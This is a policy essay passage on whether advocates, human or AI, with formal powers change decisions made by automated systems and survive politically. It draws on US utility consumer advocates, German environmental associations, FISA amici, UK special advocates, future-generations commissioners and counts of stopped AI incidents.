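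Shared errors matter most when an AI surrogate opposes an AI decision. Suppose the benefits office's model and a charity's AI surrogate are each wrong about a fraction *e* of claimants. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong about the same claimant in *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*) of cases. If *e* is 10%, the office's model makes 100 mistakes among 1,000 claimants. If the errors are unrelated, both systems are wrong about 10 people, and the surrogate catches the other 90 mistakes. If the surrogate runs on the same underlying model and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong about 64 people, and the surrogate catches only 36 mistakes.

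The second surrogate would also raise 36 mistaken objections instead of 90, so the office might well consider it more sensible and prefer it. These numbers are invented, but if a model has learned that people who don't answer letters have usually lost interest, it may treat Ruth's silence as lost interest whichever side it is used for. Buying the surrogate from another company should help, though perhaps not enough if both companies trained their models on much of the same text.

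Someone must also write the surrogate's instructions. "Protect Ruth's income" and "respect Ruth's wish to be left alone" could lead to opposite answers when the office offers to send a visitor. Albrecht wants people to own their digital counterparts and be able to adjust them until the counterparts reflect their priorities. That is a good rule for people who can do it, but Ruth can't, so her daughter, the charity or the office must choose the instructions for her. If the office chooses, it can rewrite them until the surrogate stops objecting. To silence a charity, the office would at least have to leave it out of the next meeting, where someone might notice its absence.

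A human advocate could use AI to find cases without relying on it to say what anyone wants. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let courts, legislators and the public question large government records much more easily than they can now. The charity would need access to the files, but it could then have software search all 1,000 closures for mentions of memory problems and decide for itself which to challenge. Missing a case would be bad for the person concerned, but the charity would not be using the software to tell a tribunal what she wants.

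### Counting outsiders or answering to them

A developer might instead design the system making the decision to consider other people's interests. Suppose an airline's AI agent can move a customer to an earlier flight by cancelling another passenger's seat. It estimates that the change is worth £60 to the customer and costs the other passenger £40, so it goes ahead. The agent has counted the other passenger's interests, which is better than ignoring them. But she was on her way to a funeral and had no chance to say so, and the company that wrote the agent's instructions also decided how much her inconvenience should count.

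Raising the weight would protect more passengers, and it may be the most anyone can do about small losses in a system that acts within seconds. But the outsider would still depend on the agent's estimate and the company's goodwill, and in Pettit's terms the company could still interfere with her at will. For example, it could halve the weight in a later version to please paying customers, without her ever finding out.

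Her representatives, such as a passengers' association, could instead call on an advocate. The association could then file an objection that puts the cancellation on hold, explain why £40 is the wrong figure, and get a decision from someone who doesn't work for the airline. The advocate might be an AI system, if the association chose its instructions and could replace it. The agent's own concern for outsiders would still be useful, because it would leave the association with fewer cancellations to fight.

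## Whether advocates with formal powers change outcomes

Even if Ruth's charity knew exactly what she wanted and had the files, standing and a right of appeal, it might still lose every case, or win only when the office was about to concede anyway. Nobody can rerun a decision without the advocate to see whether the outcome would have been different. The best evidence comes from advocates who have had formal powers for years, though none has a veto: American lawyers for electricity customers, German environmental associations, outside lawyers at a secret American court, and British lawyers who see secret evidence.

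### Lawyers for electricity customers

In the United States, state commissions regulate the prices of electricity companies that have local monopolies. At a hearing called a rate case, the commission decides, among other things, how much profit a company may earn on its shareholders' investment. If the commission allows too much, each household loses a few dollars a year, which is not enough to make anyone hire an expert. From the 1970s, as bills rose steeply, most states created a public office to represent customers in these hearings. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, count 33 states with such an office. In 2009, a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and an annual budget of $1 million to $2 million.

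These offices have much of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for a third party in regulation. They receive everything the company files with the commission, bring their own witnesses and can appeal to the courts. The commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision. In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for a return of 11%. The consumer advocate hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The commission did not accept his figure but allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

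The commission might have chosen 10.045% without him, so Fremeth and colleagues analysed 1,349 major rate cases from 1980 to 2007. A state that cares about low bills may both create an advocate's office and appoint strict commissioners, so they allowed for permanent differences between states, in effect comparing each state before and after it created its office. They also allowed for changes in interest rates, fuel costs and party control. Finally, they adjusted for companies' choice of when to apply, because companies usually control the timing and may wait if they expect a hostile hearing.

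They found that commissions allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. In 2007 the average company had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, so the lower return cost it about $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. If every class of customer shared the saving in proportion, an average household would pay about $6 less a year.

Households seem to have gained more from the way commissions divided costs between homes and businesses. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that this saved an average household about $42 a year, with businesses paying more to make up the difference. They advise caution because only three states created an advocate during the period the estimate covers. If the estimate is right, the advocates mainly shifted costs from households to businesses, which could at least afford lawyers. Defenders of consultation worry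 about this kind of shift.

Advocates also seem to have discouraged rate cases. Companies in states with an advocate were 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case in any given year. Having fewer cases helps customers when costs are rising, because prices stay the same. But when interest rates fall, a company with a generous return from an earlier case has good reason to avoid a new one. An advocate can ask for a hearing but rarely gets it, because it is hard to prove that profits are excessive.

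The before-and-after comparison can also overstate an advocate's effect. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions predicted which states created an advocate better than economic conditions did. A legislature that suddenly wants lower bills might create the office and pressure the commission in the same year, and the comparison would then attribute the effects of both to the advocate.

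Fremeth and colleagues tried to solve this by using ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints about government. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have a consumer advocate, and ombudsmen take no part in rate cases. When the researchers used the presence of an ombudsman to predict the presence of an advocate, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. But states that choose to have an ombudsman may also choose tough commissioners, so the larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Advocates most likely lower returns somewhat, but how much of the 0.45 points they caused remains uncertain.

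### Florida's settlements

Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, dates from 1974. In the early 2000s it had about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, while the commission it argued before had 386 staff and $27 million. It could fight a case at a hearing or negotiate a settlement with the company. The commission had to approve any settlement, and nearly always did.

*Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) examines 233 decisions made between 1976 and 2002 on electricity, gas and telephone companies. In 93 of them the commission was reviewing whether a company earned too much, and in another 82 the company wanted to charge more.

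| | Public Counsel settled | Public Counsel did not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of high earnings | 29 | 64 |
| Average cut in what customers paid | $49.6 million | $6.7 million |
| Requests to charge more | 6 | 76 |
| Average increase requested | $8.1 million | $60.4 million |
| Share of the requested increases that the commission allowed | 34.7% | 52.2% |

The 29 settlements account for 77% of the money that earnings reviews returned to customers. However, Public Counsel could also oppose a company at the hearing, and often did, so the right-hand column does not show what happens without an advocate. The table compares two ways of using an advocate, and the advocate helped to choose between them. Littlechild points out that an office representing customers would rather sign its name to a price cut than to an increase. Public Counsel may also have settled the requests where the company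 had the weakest case. In 1988, settlement talks with the telephone company Southern Bell failed, and the commission ordered its largest cut up to then.

In *The Bird in Hand*, Littlechild (2007) estimated what the electricity settlements changed by comparing their terms with the commission's earlier decisions, its staff's analyses and, where he could, the parties' opening positions. He concluded that the settlements had cut charges by more than $3 billion, and that about three quarters of the cuts might never have happened otherwise. This is an expert's judgement about confidential negotiations, so others cannot verify it by calculation. It is plausible partly because the companies got something in return that a commission following its usual methods might not have offered, including more flexible accounting and schemes that let them share extra revenue with customers.

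Public Counsel's influence depended on companies wanting its signature on settlements. In 2012 Florida Power & Light, the state's largest electricity company, asked for an extra $516.5 million a year. Seven experts for Public Counsel testified that the company's prices should fall. The company then settled with groups representing industrial users, hospitals and federal agencies for an increase starting at $378 million a year, and the commission approved a modified version. Public Counsel argued that the commission could not lawfully approve a settlement over its objection.

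The Florida Supreme Court disagreed. In *Citizens of the State of Florida vs. Florida Public Service Commission*, Labarga (2014) wrote for the court that the commission sets prices independently and doesn't need Public Counsel's approval. Public Counsel had a right to take part fully, and it had done so in more than ten days of hearings. In a 1976 case, by contrast, the commission granted an increase before Public Counsel could present its evidence. The court called that plainly improper but said that ordering a refund for that reason alone would be unduly harsh on the company.

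Much the same thing happened in 2025, when Florida Power & Light settled with a group that included industrial users, petrol station chains and Walmart. Public Counsel and several consumer groups wrote a competing settlement, but the commission's chairman dismissed it, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025). After hearing 52 witnesses, the commission unanimously approved the company's settlement, worth $6.9 billion over four years according to E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*. Some commissioners said they were concerned that Public Counsel had not signed.

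Public Counsel appealed to the state supreme court in February 2026 (Legal Newsline, 2026) and also asked the Florida Public Service Commission to reconsider. In its *Order Granting Customer Majority Parties’ Joint Request for Oral Argument* (2026), the commission corrected a sentence that wrongly said nobody had submitted written testimony on the company's energy-saving record, but the settlement stood. Public Counsel could still examine the files, call experts and appeal, but the company had found other customers to sign the settlement, who had their own interests.

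### German associations and the cases they choose

A German administrative court normally hears only people who claim that an authority has violated their own rights. This excludes a case brought in the name of a black stork, or by a walker who merely enjoys seeing one. Germany's Environmental Appeals Act makes an exception for recognised environmental associations, largely because European law and an international treaty, the Aarhus Convention, require it. These associations can challenge decisions such as permits for motorways or mines without showing that they have suffered injury themselves.

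Schmidt and Wozny (2023) put the associations' success rate in 2022 at about 44%, against roughly 12% for administrative suits in general. They classed half of the 2022 cases as open, so the 44% figure may not be final. Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Studien belegen Wirksamkeit der Umweltverbandsklage* (2024), a leaflet from the federal environment agency, says that nearly half of association suits succeed wholly or partly, and presents this as proof that the suits work.

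The two rates describe very different sets of cases. Administrative courts also deal with asylum claims, school places and many other disputes. A family facing deportation will appeal even if its chances are poor, whereas an environmental association can decline a weak case and wait for a better one. UfU (2024), a report from an independent environmental research institute in Berlin, found that only about 10% of recognised associations sued between 2021 and 2023. The institute thought the share might reach 20% at most once researchers had identified all the claimants. UfU (2025) counted 208 cases over those three years, or about 69 a year.

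Kruse and Blessenohl (2025), writing for the association NABU, say that limited resources lead associations to sue only when their prospects are good. Zschiesche (2024) says that many suits, especially urgent ones, would be impossible without a group of highly specialised and committed lawyers.

Careful choice of cases could produce the whole gap, even if associations argued no better in court than anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that associations could challenge 500 decisions a year and a court would overturn 60 of them, or 12%. If they sue over 70 and win 31, or 44%, they have picked about half of the unlawful decisions and about one in eleven of the lawful ones. A good environmental lawyer with access to the file could probably choose that well.

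Choosing cases well still matters, because if nobody else could have brought those 31 cases, 31 unlawful decisions would have stood without the associations. A high success rate isn't evidence of this. An association that sued over only three indefensible permits and won every time would score 100% while leaving 57 unlawful decisions unchallenged. A better measure would be the number of unlawful decisions the associations stopped that no neighbour or landowner could have challenged, which can't be worked out from the published success rates.

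Winning in court does not guarantee that an association will change the outcome. If a court rejects a permit because the authority did not survey bats, the authority can often do the survey and reissue the permit. A suit ordinarily suspends a German permit, but legislators have removed that effect for many projects, including large wind turbines. For those projects, the association must ask a judge for an urgent order to prevent construction from starting before the case is decided.

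Associations have also sued over city air pollution, most famously to force authorities to consider banning older diesel cars. Töller's literature study separates what authorities put in their clean-air plans from changes in measured pollution. This distinction is useful because air also gets cleaner when drivers replace old cars, regardless of court orders.

Associations might have their largest effect before anyone sues, if officials prepare permits more carefully because they expect a challenge. An earlier evaluation that Umweltbundesamt summarises found a success rate of 48.6%, which rose to 51.4% when the researchers counted effects on official procedures before litigation. The difference is small, but some of these effects would be easy to miss, such as officials quietly moving a planned motorway away from a marsh.

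### Outside lawyers at the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. It usually hears only from the government, and the targets rarely find out. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which created a pool of security-cleared outsiders, mostly lawyers, who can argue for privacy and civil liberties.

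The judge must appoint a lawyer if a case raises a new or significant question of law, but she decides whether it does, and she can still decline if she finds the appointment inappropriate. The court's published statistics show a handful of appointments in most years, compared with hundreds of applications. An appointed lawyer sees the documents that the judge considers relevant and has no client to consult. The government can appeal if it loses, but the lawyer has no right to appeal, although the court can itself send a legal question to a higher court.

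These lawyers have had some success. In 2015 Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI could search too freely for Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702, a programme aimed at foreigners abroad. The judge ruled against her but required the FBI to report some of the searches. In 2018 she and two colleagues raised similar concerns, and another judge found the FBI's rules inadequate. The government appealed, and the higher court upheld the part of his ruling about recording searches for Americans. The FBI then changed its procedures.

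The outside lawyers probably influenced the decision. But by 2018 the government had also admitted to many improper searches, so the judge might have reached the same decision without the lawyers. There are no comparable cases to help measure their effect, because judges appoint outside lawyers in the hardest cases and hear the routine ones alone.

The arrangement can miss factual problems, as the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, shows. The court approved four applications to surveil him without appointing an outside lawyer. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The 2015 act required a lawyer for difficult legal questions but not for doubtful facts. Even an appointed lawyer would have struggled to spot facts the FBI had left out without access to the FBI's files.

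In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 to give the outside lawyers a larger role and better access to documents, but the bill never became law. A narrower measure, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, normally required the court to appoint one of these lawyers when it reviewed the Section 702 programme, generally once a year, but let the judge decline if an appointment would cause undue delay. In these reviews, the act limited the lawyer to issues the judge identified and gave her no right to appeal.

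### Special advocates in Britain

The British Parliament created the role of special advocate in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation on national security grounds had no proper way to challenge the secret case against him. The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, appoints a security-cleared barrister to represent the person's interests in the part of the hearing they can't attend. The barrister argues for the government to disclose more and tests the evidence that remains secret.

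The advocate can talk freely to the person until she reads the secret evidence. After that, she generally needs the court's permission to communicate with him about the case, and the government can object. Suppose the secret evidence includes a claim that he met a terrorist in Leeds on 4 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but she can't ask him. He can still write to her, but he has to guess what would be useful.

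Special advocates have nonetheless helped to win cases. In 2004 the immigration commission that hears these cases ruled that the government had wrongly detained a Libyan man, known as M, as a suspected terrorist. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision and praised the contribution that special advocates could make. In 2006 a special advocate was able to notice that officials had given inconsistent accounts of the same forged passport in two men's cases because he happened to be acting in both.

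The House of Lords eased the main restriction in 2009. It ruled that a person under a control order, which could confine a terrorism suspect to his home for much of the day, must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. The government dropped some orders rather than disclose more. The ruling followed a decision by the European Court of Human Rights earlier that year, so special advocates were only partly responsible for the change.

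The advocates have been among the system's sharpest critics. In 2011 most of them signed a statement calling secret hearings inherently unfair. They complained that the government disclosed material late and that in practice they couldn't call witnesses to answer it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had heard similar evidence in 2007 and found it hard not to call the system "Kafkaesque". In 2022 Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the use of secret evidence in civil cases, recommended more resources for the office that supports special advocates.

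Nobody has published a success rate for special advocates comparable to the German one. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because many of the judgments are secret, and because a special advocate might help a person most by getting one paragraph disclosed that lets his ordinary lawyer win the case in open court.

### What goes with influence

The two institutions with the most powers also have the clearest record of influence. The table shows the surveillance court's rules under the acts of 2015 and 2024.

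| | US utility advocates | German associations | Surveillance court's lawyers | UK special advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Public budget | Mainly their own funds | The court pays | The government pays |
| Access to the file | All that the company files with the commission | The authority's file, once in court | What the judge considers relevant | The secret evidence, but little contact with the client afterwards |
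| Starting a case | Can ask for one, but seldom gets it | Yes | No | No |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes | No | Can argue the secret part of the person's appeal |
| Measured result | Returns about 0.45 points lower | About 44% of suits won in 2022, against 12% for ordinary suits | None | None |

There are good reasons to expect each of these powers to help, but comparing four institutions cannot isolate the effect of any one power. The American utility advocates and the German associations have most of the powers together, so their effects cannot be separated. These advocates and associations also work in public, where researchers can measure their results, while the surveillance court's lawyers and the special advocates might achieve more than outsiders know. Judges may also be more willing to question an electricity company than a security service, whatever powers the advocate has.

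The details count against relying on a single power. Special advocates can read evidence that the people they represent will never see, but they may not know what is wrong with it without discussing it with those people. The associations can start cases but can afford only about 70 a year. Fremeth and colleagues also doubt that their American results would carry over to Britain, where a regulator was much less obliged to answer an advocate's evidence in its decision. If they are right, Ruth's charity would need both the right to make arguments and a tribunal that must address them.

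Better evidence might come from places that change only one power at a time. Fremeth and colleagues list four states, California, Kansas, New Jersey and South Carolina, that have changed the scope of their advocates' authority since creating them. Comparing rate cases before and after each change could show which powers matter, provided that the legislature didn't replace the commissioners at the same time. Until someone makes that comparison, a legislature that wants the American or German results would be safer copying all the powers than guessing which one it can leave out.

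## Whether powers to block survive politically

A legislature that gave Ruth's charity all of these powers could take them back a few years later. One argument is that it probably would, because politicians abolish any advocate strong enough to obstruct them and leave alone only those too weak to matter. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, made the first half of this argument to the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The committee's report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), records that they warned against overly powerful commissioners and gave Israel's as an example.

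Offices in Israel, Hungary and the Swiss canton of Zurich had real powers and lost them, while the Welsh office has few powers and still exists, so all of them seem to fit the argument.

### Israel's right to more time

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. The founding law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), covered twelve fields, including health, education, technology and the economy. The commissioner received every bill and picked out those that mattered to future generations. The committee handling such a bill had to invite him and allow him "reasonable time", with no maximum number of days, to collect data and prepare an opinion, but he had no veto. He could also demand documents from ministries, councils and state companies, unless a minister thought releasing them would endanger security, foreign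 relations or public safety.

A committee can't finish with a bill while it waits for an opinion, so the right to more time was also a power to delay. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to hold the post. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that he could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked antagonising everyone. He therefore rarely used the power, and then only behind the scenes. A flow chart in the commission's brochure suggests how this might have worked. If he and a committee had already agreed on changes, the bill could go to its final votes without a written opinion from him. The committee would keep to its timetable and Shoham would get his amendment, but outsiders would find such deals hard to count.

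His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset appointed nobody to replace him. A later review by Teschner for the Knesset's research centre attributed this to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that an outsider was making moral judgements that belonged to elected politicians. This is good evidence for the gloomy argument because it comes from the people the commissioner had obstructed.

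The timing, however, suggests that the post stayed empty because its sponsors had left parliament. All six members who proposed the law belonged to Shinui, a secular liberal party that lost all its seats in the 2006 election, just as the post fell vacant. Opponents could then keep it empty simply by not appointing a successor.

### Hungary merges its ombudsmen

Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, after lobbying by the campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future) and with strong support from the president, László Sólyom. According to CONVERGE, a research project, parliament elected the first commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008, and he had about 40 staff by the end of that year.

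Fülöp could investigate complaints and go to court, so he came much closer than Shoham to having a power to block. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, published in 2010, called his powers "strong and very specific". Johnson and Asquith, who interviewed him that year, halfway through his six-year term, described enforcing environmental law as part of his mission.

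In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. At the time, Hungary had four separate commissioners, for civil rights, minorities, privacy and future generations. From January 2012, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights took over protecting rights, with one deputy for minorities and another for future generations, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office*. Responsibility for privacy went to a new authority.

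Fülöp became a deputy but resigned after eight months. The International Ombudsman Institute's *HUNGARY* (2012) dates his resignation to 29 August 2012. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the office's own account, attributes it to the merger. In *The End of a New Hope* (2012), Kiss wrote that the office had been "a great success" and that the new constitution had significantly downgraded it. Kiss was hardly neutral, since he was writing for a network that Fülöp had helped to found.

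The merger supports the gloomy argument less well than the Israeli case does, because it also removed the separate commissioner for minorities, who had no particular power over factories or motorways. A government that wanted fewer independent critics would have merged the offices even if Fülöp had never gone to court. It may also have disliked his cases, but a reform that affected all four commissioners doesn't show that.

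Some of the power to block survived. Parliament still elects the deputy for future generations, and the Constitutional Court can annul laws in cases that the ombudsman brings, according to *Institutions*, from Hungary's National Council for Sustainable Development (NCSD). But the deputy can now reach a court only by persuading the ombudsman, a superior with many other concerns, to bring a case.

### Zurich's lawyer for animals

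Zurich's voters approved an advocate for animals in 1991, with 83% in favour. Antoine Goetschel, the third and last person to hold the post, said in *Zurich's Dr Dolittle is a lawyer* (Narayanan) that it was needed because someone accused of cruelty could hire a lawyer, while nobody represented the animal. The advocate was a party to criminal cases in which an animal was the victim. He could read the file and argue for a conviction, but he couldn't close a farm or stop an experiment. His influence came from making it harder for a prosecutor to drop a case quietly.

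Ellner (2010), in *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt*, reported that Zurich had handled 92 to 190 animal cases a year over the previous decade, more than any other canton. In 2009 it had 172, while Valais had one. Zurich has more than four times as many people as Valais, so it had roughly 40 times as many cases per head. An animal-law foundation credited the advocate with the difference and argued that cruelty was probably no rarer elsewhere. But Goetschel had set up the foundation, and a canton willing to pay for an advocate may also have keener police and vets.

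In 2010 campaigners forced a national vote on requiring every canton to have such an advocate, though Goetschel had warned them that they were putting his post at risk. According to the Library of Congress' *Animals Suing Their Owners* (2018), 70.5% voted against the proposal nationally and 63.5% in Zurich. One of Goetschel's cases may have hurt the campaign. After an angler told a local newspaper about his ten-minute struggle to land a 22-pound pike, Goetschel recommended prosecuting him for cruelty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed?*. The court acquitted the angler.

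The Library of Congress says that Zurich's parliament decided to abolish the post after the vote. According to Ellner, some members did call for abolition then, but at almost the same time the parliament had already repealed the post, without noticing, while revising its criminal-procedure rules. Swiss cantons were rewriting these rules to fit a new federal code. If Ellner is right, the advocate lost his job through an oversight, though members might well have abolished the post deliberately a few months later.

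The work went to a lawyer in the canton's veterinary office, who was to spend about 40% of her time on criminal cases. Goetschel's post had been about half-time. The veterinary office already had the rights of a party, including the right to appeal, and its head expected cases to continue at the same level. Claudio Zanetti, a member of parliament, had proposed removing the office's rights too, but by December 2010 he had told Ellner that he would be satisfied if the new lawyer cost no more than the 70,000 francs a year Goetschel had received. Zurich's animals still had a representative in court, but she was no longer independent, and a lawyer employed by the veterinary office may hesitate to criticise its inspections.

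### Wales and the power to recommend

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner to act as "a guardian" of future generations' interests, but gave the role none of the legal powers guardians usually have. Minnis (2026) lists the commissioner's powers in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd. The commissioner can advise 55 public bodies, review how they apply the Act, carry out research and make recommendations, but can't suspend or cancel anything.

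The force of the commissioner's recommendations is easy to misread. Minnis says public bodies must take "all reasonable steps" to follow them, while the present commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Senedd committee that bodies had to respond to his recommendations but did not have to follow them. The Act supports both descriptions because it requires a body to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course.

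Walker called formal reviews, under section 20 of the Act, his strongest power. By March 2026 the office had carried out only two, both under his predecessor, Sophie Howe. She told the committee that reviews were expensive, but threatening one had sometimes been enough. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, said in the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026) that the reviews had succeeded and that the commissioner's work had helped bring about a new legal duty on public purchasing. One of the two reviews was of the Welsh Government itself, so Hutt's praise is some evidence that the government listened. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything.

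A dispute in 2026 showed the limits of the Future Generations Commissioner's role in Wales. In October, the commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" ahead of an announcement on the M4 motorway (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). An earlier Welsh government had rejected a relief road around Newport in 2019 after Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, opposed it, though the first minister also cited its cost. If ministers revive the road, Walker can object but can't stop them.

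*Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price) reports that in November Wales's Future Generations Commissioner called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until the country had national guidance. Ministers had already used a similar power on one site in August, when they barred Cardiff Council from granting permission for a data centre on a hospital park-and-ride while they considered taking over the decision. *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene* (Molloy, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 people had signed a petition asking them to step in. Ministers took over the application on 11 November, the day before the council's committee was due to meet, according to *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026). Their reasons included energy, flood risk and public controversy. Welsh ministers can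 therefore put a data centre on hold for the sake of future generations, but the commissioner can only ask them to do so.

The committee wanted to change this slightly. Witnesses were split fairly evenly between those who thought the Act was too weak and those who thought enforcement would damage a cooperative relationship. In March 2026 the committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. It also wanted the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund him. The committee called it unacceptable that new accounting rules had stopped him from saving money for reviews.

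None of this had become law when Minnis described the office in June. But in November Walker launched a review of the move to renewable energy. It appears to be the one that Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) calls Project Ynni, and would be the third review in ten years.

The office's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Labour, whose government created it, led every Welsh government until May 2026, so no other party could have abolished it in its first decade. Plaid Cymru then took power, and Walker (2026), in *A Warning from the Future*, welcomed the new government's commitments on food, energy and nature, but six months is too short to show whether the office will last under another party.

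### Four cases chosen for their drama

Of these four offices, only Hungary's clearly came close to having a power to block. Shoham could delay a bill if he was prepared to make enemies, and Goetschel could push a prosecution forward. Wales's office, the only one to survive, was probably the weakest of the four, but that could be chance. If strength had no effect on survival, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the only survivor was the weakest.

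The selection of cases further weakens the evidence for this pattern. Suppose there were 50 strong advocates and 50 weak ones, and politicians abolished five of each. People would write about the public fights that ended the five strong ones, but hardly anyone would write about a weak office whose budget ran out. A reader who knew only about those five fights and one famous weak survivor would conclude that strong advocates get abolished, although 90% of them had survived.

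Many strong advocates have lasted. Courts have appointed guardians for centuries, and many guardians can refuse consent outright. American states have kept the lawyers who represent electricity customers, despite decades of disputes with some of the largest companies in each state. Those lawyers also seem to have lowered companies' returns, so it appears an advocate can have an effect and still survive. In Wales, the Welsh Language Commissioner sets standards for public bodies and enforces them. The Welsh Government proposed abolishing that office in 2017 but dropped the plan in 2019 after language campaigners objected.

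Those who argue that powers to block don't survive politically could reply that none of these advocates really obstructs politicians. That reply has some force. But if they also call an advocate weak simply because politicians tolerate it, no surviving advocate could count as evidence against their argument.

Politicians seem more often to remove the particular power that bothers them. German legislators, for example, let environmental associations keep suing over wind farms but removed the automatic suspension. Hungary and Zurich kept a representative but made it less independent. An advocate for people affected by AI should probably worry less about abolition than about a short amendment exempting the most important systems from any suspension.

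### What protects an advocate

The table compares the four offices with two kinds of advocate that have kept substantial powers.

| Advocate | Legal basis | Remit | Organised supporters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | Ordinary law | Twelve fields, and any others a committee added | A small party that lost its seats | Post left empty from 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Ordinary law | Mainly the environment | Environmental groups | Became a deputy in 2012 |
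| Zurich's advocate | Cantonal law | Cruelty cases | Animal-welfare groups | Veterinary office took over in 2011 |
| Wales's commissioner | Ordinary law | Most public bodies in Wales | Charities and campaigners | Survives, with no power to stop anything |
| German associations | National law, required by European law and a treaty | Environmental law | Their own members | Still sue, but with less suspension |
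| US utility advocates | State law | Prices for electricity and similar services | Customers, who also vote | Most states have one |

A treaty seems to help because the legislature can't repeal it alone. Hungary's new constitution also ended the privacy commissioner's term early, but EU law requires independent data protection authorities, so the European Commission took Hungary to court and won in 2014. Fülöp had no similar EU rule to protect him, and a national constitution would not have protected him either, because his opponents had the votes to replace it. The privacy commissioner still didn't get his job back, so even a treaty may only make abolition harder.

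An advocate with a narrow remit makes fewer enemies. A guardian who refuses a care-home placement annoys one council, while Shoham could hold up almost any member's bill. But Zurich's advocate also had a narrow remit, and one unpopular case about a pike may have turned voters against having such advocates at all.

Supporters can defend an office better if they are still organised when it is threatened. Védegylet helped to create Hungary's office but couldn't save it from a two-thirds majority. Welsh-language campaigners were still organised when ministers moved against their commissioner. People who will be born in 2080 can't campaign now, so an advocate for them depends on living people who care about the same things. The Whanganui River is better placed, because the iwi who help to choose its representatives have their own reasons to defend the arrangement.

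An advocate's survival probably depends most on whether the people it obstructs can abolish it. Shoham delayed the parliament that funded his office and was responsible for appointing his successor. Ruth's charity would obstruct a local benefits office, which can't change the law. That protection would be weaker if benefits offices everywhere used the same software. Keeping the 80 cases open costs one office £32,000 a month, a nuisance for its director. Across 100 similar offices the cost would be £38.4 million a year, and a minister who had counted on saving that money could ask parliament to take away the charity's power.

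## How AI systems have been stopped so far, and who brought the challenge

An AI system that harms people usually keeps running, so ministers have had few chances to resent an advocate for stopping one. Perez (2026), an Israeli law professor, tried to count how often such systems were stopped in *The Law of Stop*. He went through the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 incidents in which an AI system was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

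Perez counts something as a stop only if it interrupts the harm, so a later apology, software fix or lawsuit doesn't count. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the child had already been bruised.

| What stopped the other 241 systems | Incidents |
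|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez's coding scheme includes a question about who triggered each stop, but he reports no results for it, so advocates for other people could have been behind many of these stops or very few. They are most likely to be found in the 41 court orders, but even if they had won all of them, that would be 3.4% of the incidents. Some of the agencies probably acted on complaints, and some of the companies gave way to bad publicity. No one needed legal standing to get Microsoft's chatbot Tay stopped in 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was producing racist posts.

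### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 incidents, somebody had the means to stop the system and didn't use them. In the other 632, stopping the system would have required legal authority (506 incidents) or technology (126) that was missing. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

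The legal gap is widest for harms like Ruth's. Among economic harms, authority was missing in 128 incidents and technology in 11, but for autonomous systems, authority was missing in 5 and technology in 30. A right to sue would have been little use against a car that couldn't tell a white lorry from a bright sky. But 23 of those 30 incidents involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent that closes benefit cases.

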